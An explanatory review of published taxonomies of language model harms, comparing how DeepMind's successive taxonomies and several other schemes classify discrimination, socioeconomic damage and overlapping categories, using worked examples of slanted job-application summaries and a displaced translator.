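# Taxonomies of language model harms: discrimination, socioeconomic impact and how the categories overlap

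## What is a taxonomy of harms, and which ideas does it rest on?

A taxonomy of harms sorts the ways a technology can hurt people, societies or the environment into named categories. Since 2021, researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of taxonomies for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Given a run of words, a language model assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. These probabilities are the model's only output, as Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (2022). Software then draws one word after another from them, and the result reads as an answer, a summary or a story. Developers set the probabilities by adjusting the model to match enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and the model can reproduce any abuse and prejudice in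 that text.

The possible harms of a language model are harder to list than those of a car or a drug because a language model has no main use. The same system can draft a job advertisement, answer a medical question and write a fraudster's letters. It can also affect a very large number of people. At least 700 million people a week were using the leading AI systems by early 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research that grew out of an intergovernmental summit. Writing about these harms was scattered across computer science, linguistics and the social sciences, and nobody had published a comprehensive taxonomy, so Weidinger's group at the AI company DeepMind set out to organize this work. Testing teams can work through the categories in a taxonomy, and regulators can use them to count incidents of the same kind together.

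### Hazard, risk and harm

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people use interchangeably in everyday speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. The probability depends on whether people come into contact with the hazard, whether something then sets it off, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm.

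In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Khlaaf complains that writers on AI often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is that a language model's output encodes bias that harms or benefits some groups more than others. It becomes a risk only when rated for severity and likelihood, here "critical" and "occasional" (between one in a thousand and one in ten).

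Suppose an employer uses a language model to summarise job applications for a recruiter, and the model tends to write less favourable summaries when the applicant's name is typical of one ethnic minority. That tendency is the hazard, and it exists even if no employer ever uses the model. If the slant appears in one in fifty summaries of applications from that minority, and one in ten slanted summaries causes the applicant to lose an interview, the chance of harm per application is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. With 20,000 such applications, the employer should expect about forty lost interviews. The risk combines the probability of losing an interview with how much that loss matters. The harm is the loss that each of those forty people suffers. A recruiter who read every application in full would lower the risk without changing the hazard.

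Taxonomies for language models sometimes mix the three. The DeepMind taxonomy, for instance, includes the headings "Information Hazards", "Misinformation Harms" and "Malicious Uses". This matters because hazards and harms do not correspond one to one. A model that writes slurs may hurt one reader but help a content moderator build a better filter.

The engineers' definition of harm is also too narrow for this subject. ISO/IEC count damage to health, property and the environment, which would exclude the forty applicants' rejection unless it made them ill. Documents about AI have widened the definition somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition of the survey by Bengio's team, includes "social disruption" among the things a hazard can cause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that an AI system is safe, notes that safety engineers increasingly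 count some psychological harm. Neither explicitly includes a lost opportunity or an insult to a group. A taxonomy that covers discrimination and economic damage needs a broader definition, in which harm is any setback to the interests of a person, a group, a society or the environment.

### What makes a taxonomy more than a list

A taxonomy of harms sorts bad outcomes into categories according to a dividing principle. Bengio and colleagues divide dangers by how they come about, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks from the spread of the technology through society. Suresh and Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), divide harms by where in the life cycle of a machine-learning system they originate. Another taxonomy might divide them by who gets hurt. The slanted job summaries would count as a malfunction under the first principle, might be classed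 as a training data problem under the second, and would be a harm to individuals or to an ethnic group under the third. All three classifications are correct, which is why two sound taxonomies can look so different.

Categories at the same level of a taxonomy must all be based on the same principle. A scheme with the categories "fraud", "harm to children" and "chatbot harms" breaks this rule. The first is defined by the offence, the second by the victim and the third by the product, so a chatbot that defrauds a child belongs in all three.

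Most taxonomies have two or more levels. The 2026 safety report, for example, divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control, and systemic risks into effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy. Having several levels lets people make comparisons in as much detail as they need. A designer can also sort by different criteria at different levels, such as first by cause and then by victim, provided the change is deliberate and applies throughout.

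Categories need definitions as well as names. A definition of "discrimination", for example, should make clear whether the category includes a model that simply works badly in Javanese. No definition settles every case, so a usable scheme also has a rule for doubtful ones. The rule may be to file each item once, under its most serious effect or its earliest cause, or to file it under every category that fits. The percentages for the categories add up to 100 when each item has one label, but they can add up to much more when items have several, in which case they are not shares of a whole.

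Categories are mutually exclusive when no item belongs to more than one of them, and exhaustive when every item belongs to at least one. If a taxonomy of harms has both properties, each harm belongs to exactly one category. Mathematicians call such a scheme a partition.

A partition, which covers every harm without overlap, is easy to make if it need not be useful. "Intentional harms" and "all other harms" form one, but the second category includes a biased summary, a wrong drug dose and the carbon emissions of a data centre. Designers therefore use narrower categories that people recognise, which makes it harder to avoid both gaps and overlaps. For example, if a designer limits "discrimination" to unequal decisions about people, to keep it separate from "toxic language", a polite account of a country's history that leaves out a minority fits neither category. Widening "discrimination" to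 include demeaning or missing portrayals closes the gap, but every racial slur then belongs in both categories. A residual category called "other" closes gaps without creating overlaps, but the harms in it have nothing in common except that they fit no other category.

Another option is to ask several questions separately and record an answer to each. For example, four kinds of victim and three kinds of cause give twelve combinations, and adding five stages of development gives sixty. Each case fits exactly one combination, as long as each question has only one answer for it. But few people can remember sixty combinations, and many of the combinations will have no cases.

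Exhaustiveness also depends on what a scheme is meant to cover. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition had also dealt with bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. Three categories may cover the narrower field completely and still include no heading meant for the job applicants. Whatever its scope, a scheme can also miss harms that nobody has thought of. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) notes that auditors testing for bias need to know in advance which social categories matter, that they generally start from attributes protected by US law, such as race and gender, and that they can miss a group they did not know to look for. Similarly, a taxonomy's author can show that a scheme covers the known cases but not that it covers every case.

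### Allocative, representational and quality-of-service harm

Much later work on discrimination uses the distinction between allocative and representational harms, which Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew in a 2017 conference paper. Crawford lists the paper as *The Problem With Bias: Allocative Versus Representational Harms in Machine Learning*. That December, Crawford, a Microsoft researcher and co-founder of the AI Now institute, presented the distinction to a far bigger audience in a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference. The conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to Wired's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*.

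The word "bias" caused difficulty because its definition changes from discipline to discipline, as Crawford points out in the abstract of her NeurIPS lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*. In machine learning it usually refers to an estimation error or a lopsided sample, and a system can be free of bias in that sense and still treat people unjustly. Crawford focused on the consequences instead of the statistics. Gizmodo's *AI Professor Details Real-World Dangers of Algorithm Bias* reports the definitions from the lecture. Allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", as when a bank's software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm occurs when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity". Crawford's example was Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as "gorillas", a harm that doesn't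 depend on anyone losing a loan or a job.

In the lecture, Crawford described allocative harm as immediate, discrete and fairly easy to count, and representational harm as slow, diffuse and hard to formalize. One can lead to the other. Crawford cited a 2013 study by Latanya Sweeney, who found that searches for names common among Black Americans brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The advertisements link a group with crime, which is a representational harm. If an employer looks up an applicant, sees the advertisement and picks someone else because of it, the applicant also suffers an allocative harm. The distinction is therefore better suited to classifying effects than incidents, since a single incident can cause both kinds of harm.

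Later writers added quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some groups than for others. Weidinger and colleagues describe the problem without using the term. Language models work less well in languages other than the few that dominate their training data, and as of 2022 no one had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for Javanese, which more than 80 million people speak. A Javanese speaker who gets poor answers has not had an application turned down, and the answers need not portray Javanese people at all.

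It is debatable whether unequal quality of service deserves its own category. If a well-functioning assistant counts as a resource, then a bad one is an allocative harm. The case for separating the two is practical. A developer can measure error rates by language or dialect without knowing how the model will be used, whereas a denied mortgage appears only in a bank's records. The classification of unequal performance has also changed. Crawford's abstract lists it as a possible cause of bias, along with the training data and the system's goals. One of the lecture's examples of representational harm, software that wrongly detects blinking when East Asian people smile, would fit quality of service at least as well.

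### Two precursors

The distinction did not immediately make research on language more precise. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. It found that the papers' motives were often vague and inconsistent, and that many papers never stated who was harmed, how, or why it was wrong. Their methods were also poorly matched to their motives. About 21 per cent of the papers gave allocative harm as a reason, but only four of the 146 proposed a way to measure or reduce it.

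That result is strange if allocative harm is easier to count, but the likely explanation is access. Researchers can test a model's word associations on their own computers, but to count lost jobs they need an employer that uses the model and will share its records. The survey shows how researchers wrote about harms and what they measured, not how often either kind of harm occurs. Its table also shows how hard it is to make categories both exclusive and exhaustive. Blodgett's team let a paper count under several motives, so the totals overlap, and they needed a "vague/unstated" category for papers that fitted nowhere else. They recommended that researchers state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why.

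The following year Bender and colleagues moved the discussion beyond bias. They asked whether language models could be too big, and brought together three concerns that most writers had treated separately. The first is environmental harm. They cite an estimate that a single training run of BERT, a 2018 Google model that is tiny by later standards, took about as much energy as a flight across America. The second is unequal benefit. Over 90 per cent of the world's languages, with more than a billion speakers between them, had little or no support from language technology, and the technology that did exist mostly served people who were already well off. The third is bias, which they trace to who writes the text on the web. GPT-2, an OpenAI model, learned from pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Women and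 girls made up between 8.8 and 15 per cent of Wikipedia contributors. Filters can narrow the sample further. One large dataset left out every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them to do with sex, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written about their own lives.

The claim that risks and benefits "do not accrue to the same people" links the paper's three complaints. Bender's team ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, should suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. Surveys and tests of models support the points about who writes the web and what models learn from it. The claim that the same people lose on every count rests on examples, and the paper does not estimate how much training a language model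 adds to flooding anywhere. The argument is moral, and it depends on considering the three complaints together. A taxonomy that puts energy use under environmental harm, the missing Dhivehi model under unequal access and prejudice under discrimination covers each complaint but has no obvious place for the link between them.

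## How was DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks built?

DeepMind's researchers published their taxonomy twice. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) described 21 risks in six areas over more than sixty pages. In June 2022 the same 23 people presented a sixteen-page version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*, at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

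The long report came out on 8 December 2021 with two other DeepMind papers, according to AIwire's *DeepMind Experimenting with Its Nascent Gopher 280 Billion Parameter Language Model* (2021). One introduced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other a design that made training more efficient. *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) presented all three on the company's website. DeepMind was therefore listing the risks of a technology it was building. The team had access to a large model when few outsiders did, and several of the report's examples come from tests of Gopher, but a developer's own staff decided which risks went on the list.

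### Workshops, reading and grouping

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, ending more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Weidinger and colleagues describe three steps in their 2022 paper. They first held workshops and discussions at DeepMind, where researchers from several disciplines listed risks already seen in language models and tried to foresee others, an exercise known as horizon scanning. To find risks they had missed, they then searched technical research on safety and testing, work in philosophy, political science and gender studies, policy papers, civil society reports and news articles. Finally, they grouped the risks into areas by common theme.

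In the 2021 report's account, the team started with the reading and then added further risks from its own experience. Neither account gives the number of workshops, the search terms or the rule for deciding that two risks share a theme, so another team could not repeat the exercise to check whether it produced the same six areas. Weidinger's group called the result "merely a starting point" that would need updating.

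People outside DeepMind had little part in the work. Three authors also had university affiliations, and the team left collaboration with affected communities for later. This is a gap by the team's own reasoning, since they point out that some local stereotypes may be known only to the people they hurt or to researchers who do fieldwork among them.

### Observed and anticipated risks

The team labelled each risk "observed" if there was already evidence of it in language models, or "anticipated" if there was no such evidence yet but the team thought it likely enough to deserve attention. The table lists the risks in the 2022 version, with the number of entries in each version.

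| Risk area (2022 name) | Observed | Anticipated | Entries in 2021 | Entries in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination; hate speech and offensive language; exclusionary norms; lower performance for some languages and social groups | None | 4 | 4 |
| Information Hazards | Leaking sensitive information | Correctly inferring sensitive information | 3 | 2 |
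| Misinformation Harms | Spreading false or misleading information; material harm from false or poor information, e.g. in medicine or law | None | 3 | 2 |
| Malicious Uses | Cheaper and more effective disinformation | Code for cyberattacks; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; illegitimate surveillance and censorship | 4 | 4 |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | Overreliance on human-like systems; exploiting trust to obtain private information; nudging, deception or manipulation | 3 | 4 |
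| Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | Environmental harm from operating models | Greater inequality and worse jobs; damage to creative economies; unequal access to benefits | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** | **21** | **20** |

Researchers had observed all four discrimination risks but only one of the four environmental and socioeconomic risks. As with the papers on bias that Blodgett's team surveyed, the difference probably reflects what researchers could test on their own, and it does not show that discrimination was the greater harm. In 2021 most chatbots and voice assistants did not yet run on language models, so there was little economic effect to find.

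The labels also determine how much the 2022 paper says about each risk. It summarizes the evidence and discusses remedies for observed risks, but only briefly describes anticipated ones. It therefore offers no specific remedies for three of the four socioeconomic risks, although its introduction to that area suggests some general ones.

The taxonomy can count a risk as "observed" even if the main example of it harmed no one. One observed risk is material harm from bad information in fields such as medicine. The main example is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot based on GPT-3, an OpenAI model, whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and the chatbot said yes. The answer is alarming, but because no real patient was involved, the test found what safety engineers call a hazard, not actual harm.

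The team also applied the labels unevenly. They list stereotyping by "female" assistants as observed, based mainly on research on voice assistants, including a study of five South Korean products, though they acknowledged in 2021 that most such products did not use language models. They list fraud as only anticipated, even though the 2021 report mentions that publishers had withdrawn 120 computer-generated research papers in 2014. It is hard to see why evidence from older technology should count for one risk and not the other.

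### What changed between 2021 and 2022

Two risks changed labels between the 2021 and 2022 versions. Disinformation went from anticipated to observed, although both versions cite much of the same evidence, such as a student's use of GPT-3 to write a convincing fake blog. Unequal access to the benefits of language models went from observed to anticipated. Weidinger and colleagues do not explain this change, and an appendix to the 2022 paper still lists evidence for unequal benefits in large language models. The 2022 version therefore labels three of the four socioeconomic and environmental risks as anticipated, compared with two in 2021.

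The 2022 paper gives the total as twenty-one risks but describes only twenty. There really were 21 in 2021, and three changes account for the difference:

- **Information hazards** fell from three to two. The 2021 report had separate entries for leaking private information, for inferring it, and for leaking or inferring other sensitive information, such as security flaws. The 2022 paper has one entry for leaks and one for inferences.
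- **Misinformation harms** also fell from three to two. The risk that a model's advice leads users to act unethically or illegally became part of the entry on material harm.
- **Human-computer interaction harms** rose from three to four, because the team split an entry on exploiting trust and manipulating users into two.

That makes 21 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 20. The team most likely carried the old total over from the longer report. The mistake is harmless in itself, but anyone who compares taxonomies by their number of categories should count the entries.

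The change to information hazards also made that area more consistent. The two new entries differ only in how the information gets out, while the three old ones also differed in the kind of information.

Two of the six areas have new names. One of them, "Discrimination, Exclusion and Toxicity", became "Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion", and its entry on "toxic language" became "hate speech and offensive language". In 2021 the team had noted that neither toxic speech nor hate speech had an agreed definition. The area's new name is narrower than its contents, which still include ordinary swearing.

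The category "Automation, access, and environmental harms" became "Environmental and Socioeconomic harms". Automation and limited access are causes, while "socioeconomic" describes the kind of harm they lead to. The new name could cover almost any economic damage, but the category still contains the same four risks.

### What the taxonomy leaves out

The taxonomy covers the risks of operating a language model. It leaves out harms that arise earlier, such as the environmental cost of training, the ethics of the hardware supply chain, and the working conditions of the people who label training data. Weidinger and colleagues refer readers to other work on these subjects and give no further reason for excluding them.

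The taxonomy covers harms that happen while a model is in use, whatever their cause. It therefore includes the harm from a slur that a model learned in training and later produces for a user, but not the harm to an annotator who reads the same slur while preparing the training data. The taxonomy does mention low-paid work moderating the content of a finished product, as part of the risk to jobs, so it covers moderators but not annotators, even if their work for the same company is equally unpleasant.

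The limit is also hard to keep to for energy use. Most of the evidence in 2022 was about training, so the entry on operating models cites an estimate that training Gopher emitted the equivalent of 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide. DeepMind released a more efficient model design alongside the taxonomy and presented it as building on the taxonomy, partly because the design reduced the energy needed for training.

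The team also excluded risks that depend on a specific application, such as a chatbot for psychotherapy. They studied the "raw" model, which other people might build into many different products. According to the 2021 report, a model still in development may have no defined users, which makes it hard to tell whom it will affect. The one exception was general conversational agents, or chatbots, which have their own area in the taxonomy.

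This exclusion fits poorly with allocative harm. A raw model can deprive people of jobs or loans only once somebody has built it into a system that decides who gets them. The 2021 report itself uses CV-analysis software as an example of possible discrimination, and the risk would be hard to explain without such an application.

The team also left out models that combine language with images or robotics, because these need separate assessments. They excluded superintelligence because other writers had covered it. They did not weigh the risks against the benefits, so the taxonomy cannot be used to judge whether a particular model does more harm than good.

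### Six areas without a single dividing principle

Weidinger and colleagues give a "mechanism" for each of the six areas, a short statement of how its harms arise. These mechanisms are of different kinds. Three depend on the content of the model's output, which is unjust or abusive in the discrimination area, true but sensitive in information hazards, and false or misleading in misinformation. Malicious Uses depends on what the user intends, and Human-Computer Interaction Harms on the fact that people talk to the system. The environmental and socioeconomic area depends on how much the technology is used and on who gains and who loses from it.

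The 2021 report illustrates the risks in the first five areas with invented exchanges between a user and a model. It has none for the sixth, which includes the risk of greater income inequality. According to a footnote, the risks in this area do not fit a question-and-answer format.

Because the principles differ, a case can fit two areas. If a fraudster uses a friendly chatbot to talk a pensioner into revealing their bank details, the intent fits Malicious Uses and the way the chatbot wins trust fits Human-Computer Interaction Harms. The team classed false output as misinformation if the user means no harm and as a malicious use if the user sets out to mislead people, but gave no general rule for other cases.

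The 2021 report also contains the beginnings of a more consistent scheme, a list of the points at which risks originate. There are six:

1. the choice of training data
2. the model's robustness against leaking information
3. the way language models learn
4. the computing cost
5. intentional use
6. access to products built on the model

These origins do not match the six risk areas. Discrimination appears under both training data and access, while the environmental and socioeconomic area appears under computing cost, intentional use and access. Human-computer interaction does not appear at all. The team also warned that the origin of a risk is an imperfect guide to its remedy. For example, a model leaks private data because the data was in its training text, but a developer can also reduce leaks by changing the training method or restricting access to the model. The 2022 paper drops the list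 of origins.

Mixing classification principles lets a privacy specialist, a fraud investigator and a labour economist each find an area that matches their work, which suits the team's aim of dividing the subject into "smaller, actionable pieces". Repeating a risk does little harm in a checklist. The mixture is a bigger problem for counting incidents, because the totals depend on whether the person sorting them looks first at the output, the user's intent or the type of product.

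### The 2023 successor

In October 2023, a partly different team at Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind) moved from listing risks to testing for them. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) also extended the subject from text to images, audio and video. It drew on system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how the parts of a complex system interact. Checking each part separately may be enough in a tightly controlled industrial process, but not when people use software in ways its makers did not plan. Whether an AI system's output does harm depends on who is using it, for what purpose and in what setting.

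The team therefore proposed three layers of evaluation, each of which takes more of the context into account:

- **Capability:** what the system and its technical components do. For misinformation, a tester might measure how often the system produces false statements.
- **Human interaction:** what happens when people use the system. An experiment might show whether they believe the false statements, and whether a label on AI-generated content makes a difference.
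- **Systemic impact:** what the system does to society, the economy or the natural environment. Researchers might study whether public trust in the media falls, which also depends on things like the strength of fact-checking organisations.

For slanted summaries of job applications, the three layers would be the wording of the summaries, recruiters' response to them, and hiring across the labour market. Studying the whole labour market could reveal an effect too small to notice at any one employer. Testers can work on all three layers at once, and the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, deliberately trying to make a system misbehave tests its capabilities and also shows how difficult it is for a person to misuse.

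The layers are separate from the categories of harm, so a tester can examine any category at any layer. The team used the eighteen combinations of six categories and three layers to map existing tests. They based the categories on several earlier taxonomies, including their own, and did not present them as a new research contribution. The taxonomy again has 21 entries.

| 2022 area | Closest 2023 area | Entries in 2023 |
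|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | Representation & Toxicity Harms | Unfair representation; unfair capability distribution; toxic content |
| Misinformation Harms | Misinformation Harms | False beliefs; erosion of trust in public information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Information Hazards | Information & Safety Harms | Privacy infringement; dissemination of dangerous information |
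| Malicious Uses | Malicious Use | Influence operations; fraud; defamation; security threats |
| Human-Computer Interaction Harms | Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms | Violation of personal integrity; persuasion and manipulation; overreliance; misappropriation and exploitation |
| Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms | Unfair distribution of benefits; environmental damage; inequality and precarity; damage to creative economies; exploitative data sourcing |

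The fifth area's defining principle changed the most, from how people use the system (by talking to it) in 2022 to what they could lose (their autonomy and integrity) in 2023. The area can now include a fake video of someone who has never used a chatbot. Malicious Use is still defined by intent, so the scheme still mixes principles.

The area names no longer include "discrimination", but they include "toxicity" again. Exclusionary norms no longer have their own entry, although unfair representation includes failing to represent a group at all. The entry for surveillance and censorship is also gone, and there is a new one for defamation.

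The 2023 team reversed two of the earlier limits on scope. Environmental damage now includes the effects of developing a model as well as using it. The entry on exploitative data sourcing, listed in the socioeconomic area as a harm to workers, covers the treatment of data annotators, such as their exposure to toxic material.

Instead of labelling risks as observed or anticipated, Weidinger and colleagues mark individual examples as real-world or hypothetical. Thirteen of the 21 entries have at least one real-world example. Fraud, only anticipated in 2022, is now one of them because scammers had imitated the voices of people their victims trusted. Those scams used synthetic audio, so they show that the wider field had changed but not that language models were responsible. The real-world example for inequality, also anticipated in 2022, is worse pay and less secure work for creative professionals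 such as illustrators.

Environmental damage seems to have moved in the opposite direction. Both earlier versions classed it as observed, but the 2023 version marks its only example, a net increase in carbon emissions from widespread use of AI models, as hypothetical. That label applies to the example, and the team had not concluded that AI's energy use was harmless. A net increase is harder to prove than the emissions of a single model because it also depends on what people would have done without AI. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a later Google DeepMind report, concludes that similar evaluation methods apply to established and emerging harms.

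## How do the other main taxonomies divide the same harms?

Other groups have sorted many of the same harms by different principles, starting from different material, including research articles, reported incidents, laws and company rules. Two cases help to compare the results. In the first, a case of discrimination, the employer's language model writes slanted summaries that keep some minority applicants from getting an interview. In the second, a case of socioeconomic harm, a translator loses most of their clients to a language model. Few of the schemes have a single category for either case.

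### By kind of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built their taxonomy from other people's research. Eight of the eleven authors worked at Google. A search of a large index of computing literature gave them 85 articles, and references and the publications of NGOs and professional bodies supplied another 125 sources. They discarded 38 and analysed the remaining 172, which deal with algorithms of all kinds and not only language models. They then grouped the harms into five categories with twenty subtypes:

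- Representational harms are stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and alienating groups, denying people the chance to identify themselves, and treating social categories as facts of nature.
- Allocative harms are opportunity loss and economic loss.
- Quality-of-service harms are alienation, increased labour (such as having to change one's accent for a voice assistant), and loss of the service or its benefits.
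- Interpersonal harms damage relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self. The subtypes are loss of agency or control, technology-facilitated violence, diminished health and well-being, and privacy violations.
- Social system harms affect society at large. The subtypes are information harms, cultural harms, political and civic harms, macro socio-economic harms, and environmental harms.

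Shelby's team kept the first three terms because researchers already largely agreed on their meaning. However, the team's search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so the review was certain to find articles that use them. Before the final grouping, the team had 35 distinct descriptions of harm in the three established categories and 134 in the other two. The two newer categories therefore cover a more varied set of harms. Interpersonal harm, for example, includes stalking by a former partner, the leak of private data and a collision caused by an algorithm.

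None of the five categories is called "discrimination". The slanted summaries are a representational harm because they demean a group, and the lost interviews are an allocative harm because they are an opportunity loss.

Socioeconomic harm also falls into two categories. Economic loss is allocative, while unemployment, the exploitation of workers and the digital divide are macro socio-economic harms, which belong to the social system category. The boundary is unclear for creative work. As an example of economic loss, Shelby and colleagues quote the DeepMind taxonomy on language models that make artists' work less profitable. They cite the same paper under macro socio-economic harms, for damage to creative economies. On this reading, the translator's lost income is allocative and the decline of translation as a profession is a social system harm, but the team does not say how widespread the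 losses must be to count as a social system harm. The translator's loss may not qualify as allocative either, because the definition of that category refers to historically marginalised groups.

Reported incidents are a check on which harms researchers choose to write about. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on AIAAIC, a public record of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. More than 25 volunteers took part, without corporate or government funding. They wanted categories that journalists, campaigners and the general public could understand.

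The volunteers based their first version on the record itself, earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and a survey of the record's users. Between February and April 2024 they tried it out on a sample of 39 incidents, less than 3 per cent of the record. They made over 1,000 annotations, compared their answers and rewrote definitions that had caused disagreement. Nobody outside the group had yet tested the taxonomy when they published it.

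The resulting taxonomy lists 69 specific harms of nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. Most types correspond to something people can lose, such as their health, reputation or money.

Discrimination is a specific harm under human rights, but stereotyping comes under societal and cultural harm, dehumanisation under psychological harm, and the loss of a job opportunity under financial harm. The applicants would therefore appear under both human rights and financial harm. The translator's "livelihood loss" is a financial harm, but "job loss" is a societal and cultural one. Neither belongs to the political and economic type, where many people would look first. That type includes economic instability and the concentration of power, although its definition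 mentions only political beliefs, political institutions and government services.

Abercrombie and colleagues accept such overlaps and let annotators choose as many harms as fit. Annotators also mark each harm as "actual" if the sources state that it happened, or "potential" if they only suggest that it is likely. These labels are more precise than DeepMind's "observed" and "anticipated", because a chatbot's advice to a fictitious patient could not count as "actual" harm.

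### By where the effect appears

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) separates harms that a developer can test for before anyone uses the model, such as stereotypes, from those that a developer cannot, such as unemployment. Thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government drew up the framework in two workshops, and thirty more researchers added to it at a conference session in 2023. Contributors then spent a year reviewing existing tests for text, images, video and audio.

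The first part of their scheme covers a "base system", a model and its components with no particular application. It has seven categories:

1. bias, stereotypes and representational harms
2. cultural values and sensitive content
3. disparate performance
4. environmental costs and carbon emissions
5. privacy and data protection
6. financial costs
7. data and content moderation labour

The second part has five categories for effects that researchers can study only in society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

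Every category in the first part connects with at least one in the second. The slant in the job summaries is a bias of the base system, and the lost interviews would come under inequality. None of the seven categories in the first part covers allocative harm, as expected, since that part considers the model without an application. The translator belongs under labour and creativity in the second part. Work also appears in the first part, because the people who label data and moderate content contribute to the system itself.

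DeepMind's 2023 team made a similar distinction but let testers examine any category of harm at any layer. Solaiman and colleagues define their categories partly by setting, which makes it easy to see which tests a developer can run straight away. But they warn that tests without context give only "narrow insights". For instance, a test for stereotypes may flag a true statement about how common lactose intolerance is in a particular population.

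In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) divide effects into those on individuals, on society and on the biosphere, which includes animals and ecosystems. They studied foundation models, large models that serve as the basis for many products. They found 167 articles by following references from a few core papers and searching five databases. They then formed 14 categories from keywords in the abstracts and counted how many papers in each category dealt with each of the three kinds of effect.

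The largest category is bias and societal prejudices, with 71 papers at the individual level. The others, in descending order at that level, are:

- misinformation, disinformation and propaganda (45)
- unreliable performance (43)
- cybersecurity (37)
- privacy (28)
- systemic social and economic harms (18)
- legal and regulatory violations (17)
- misuse (13)
- lock-in and opacity, such as reliance on proprietary software (13)
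- overdependency on computer systems (11)
- environmental effects (8)
- data harms, such as poor or toxic datasets (7)
- value misalignment (2)
- extreme or catastrophic harms (2)

The three levels don't separate these harms very well. Bias has 71 papers at the social level too, and misinformation and legal violations also each have the same number of papers at both levels. One reason may be that the team assigned a paper to a level if at least one of the harms in it had effects there. They also count 19 papers on misuse as biospheric, although misuse includes surveillance and violent content. This may be a mistake, since the figure for environmental effects is also 19.

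Discrimination again falls under more than one category. The bias category covers stereotypes and prejudice, while the unreliable performance category includes toxic output and models that work badly in some languages. The category of systemic social and economic harms ranges from monopolies and the digital divide to misleading stories about AI. At the social level, it has 24 papers, a third as many as bias. Twelve papers deal with the labour market.

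Domínguez Hernández and colleagues present the counts as a guide to the concerns in the literature, and argue that governments have paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes. The small number of papers on extreme risks supports their claim that academics wrote little about these risks. But the database search ended in July 2023 and left out reports, commentaries and opinion pieces, so it would miss any discussion in those publications. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* leaves out bias and has nearly the opposite emphasis.

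### By what the rules forbid

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), by researchers at ten universities and companies, combines government and company rules about what AI should not do into one taxonomy. It draws on eight government policies (five from China, two from the European Union and one from the United States) and 16 policies from nine AI developers, mostly lists of what customers may not do with a model. The researchers read every line by hand, extracted each risk and merged those that differed only in wording.

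They arranged the risks on four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. The table of contents, so to speak, is the top level:

- System and operational risks (38 of the 314) include attacks on computer systems and unsafe automated decisions.
- Content safety risks (79) include violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm.
- Societal risks (52) include political uses, economic harm, deception, manipulation and defamation.
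- Legal and rights-related risks (145) include discrimination, privacy violations and crime.

The last group is so large partly because the researchers counted combinations as separate risks. They combined each type of discriminatory activity with each of twenty protected characteristics, such as race, age or disability, to get 60 risks. They got another 72 by combining privacy violations with types of data. These two sets make up 42 per cent of the taxonomy. Counting them differently would have produced a much shorter list from the same documents.

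The slanted summaries come under discrimination, and perhaps also under automated decision-making, which is an operational risk. Hate speech comes under content safety, a different top-level category. Economic harm is a second-level category under societal risks. One of its subdivisions, "disempowering workers", includes undermining workers' rights, worsening their jobs, excessive surveillance and harmful disruption of the labour force.

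None of the company policies mentions disempowering workers. The category comes from a single document, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its absence from the company policies is unsurprising because they restrict what customers do with a model, and a developer has little reason to forbid an ordinary commercial use, such as a publisher replacing its translators with a language model.

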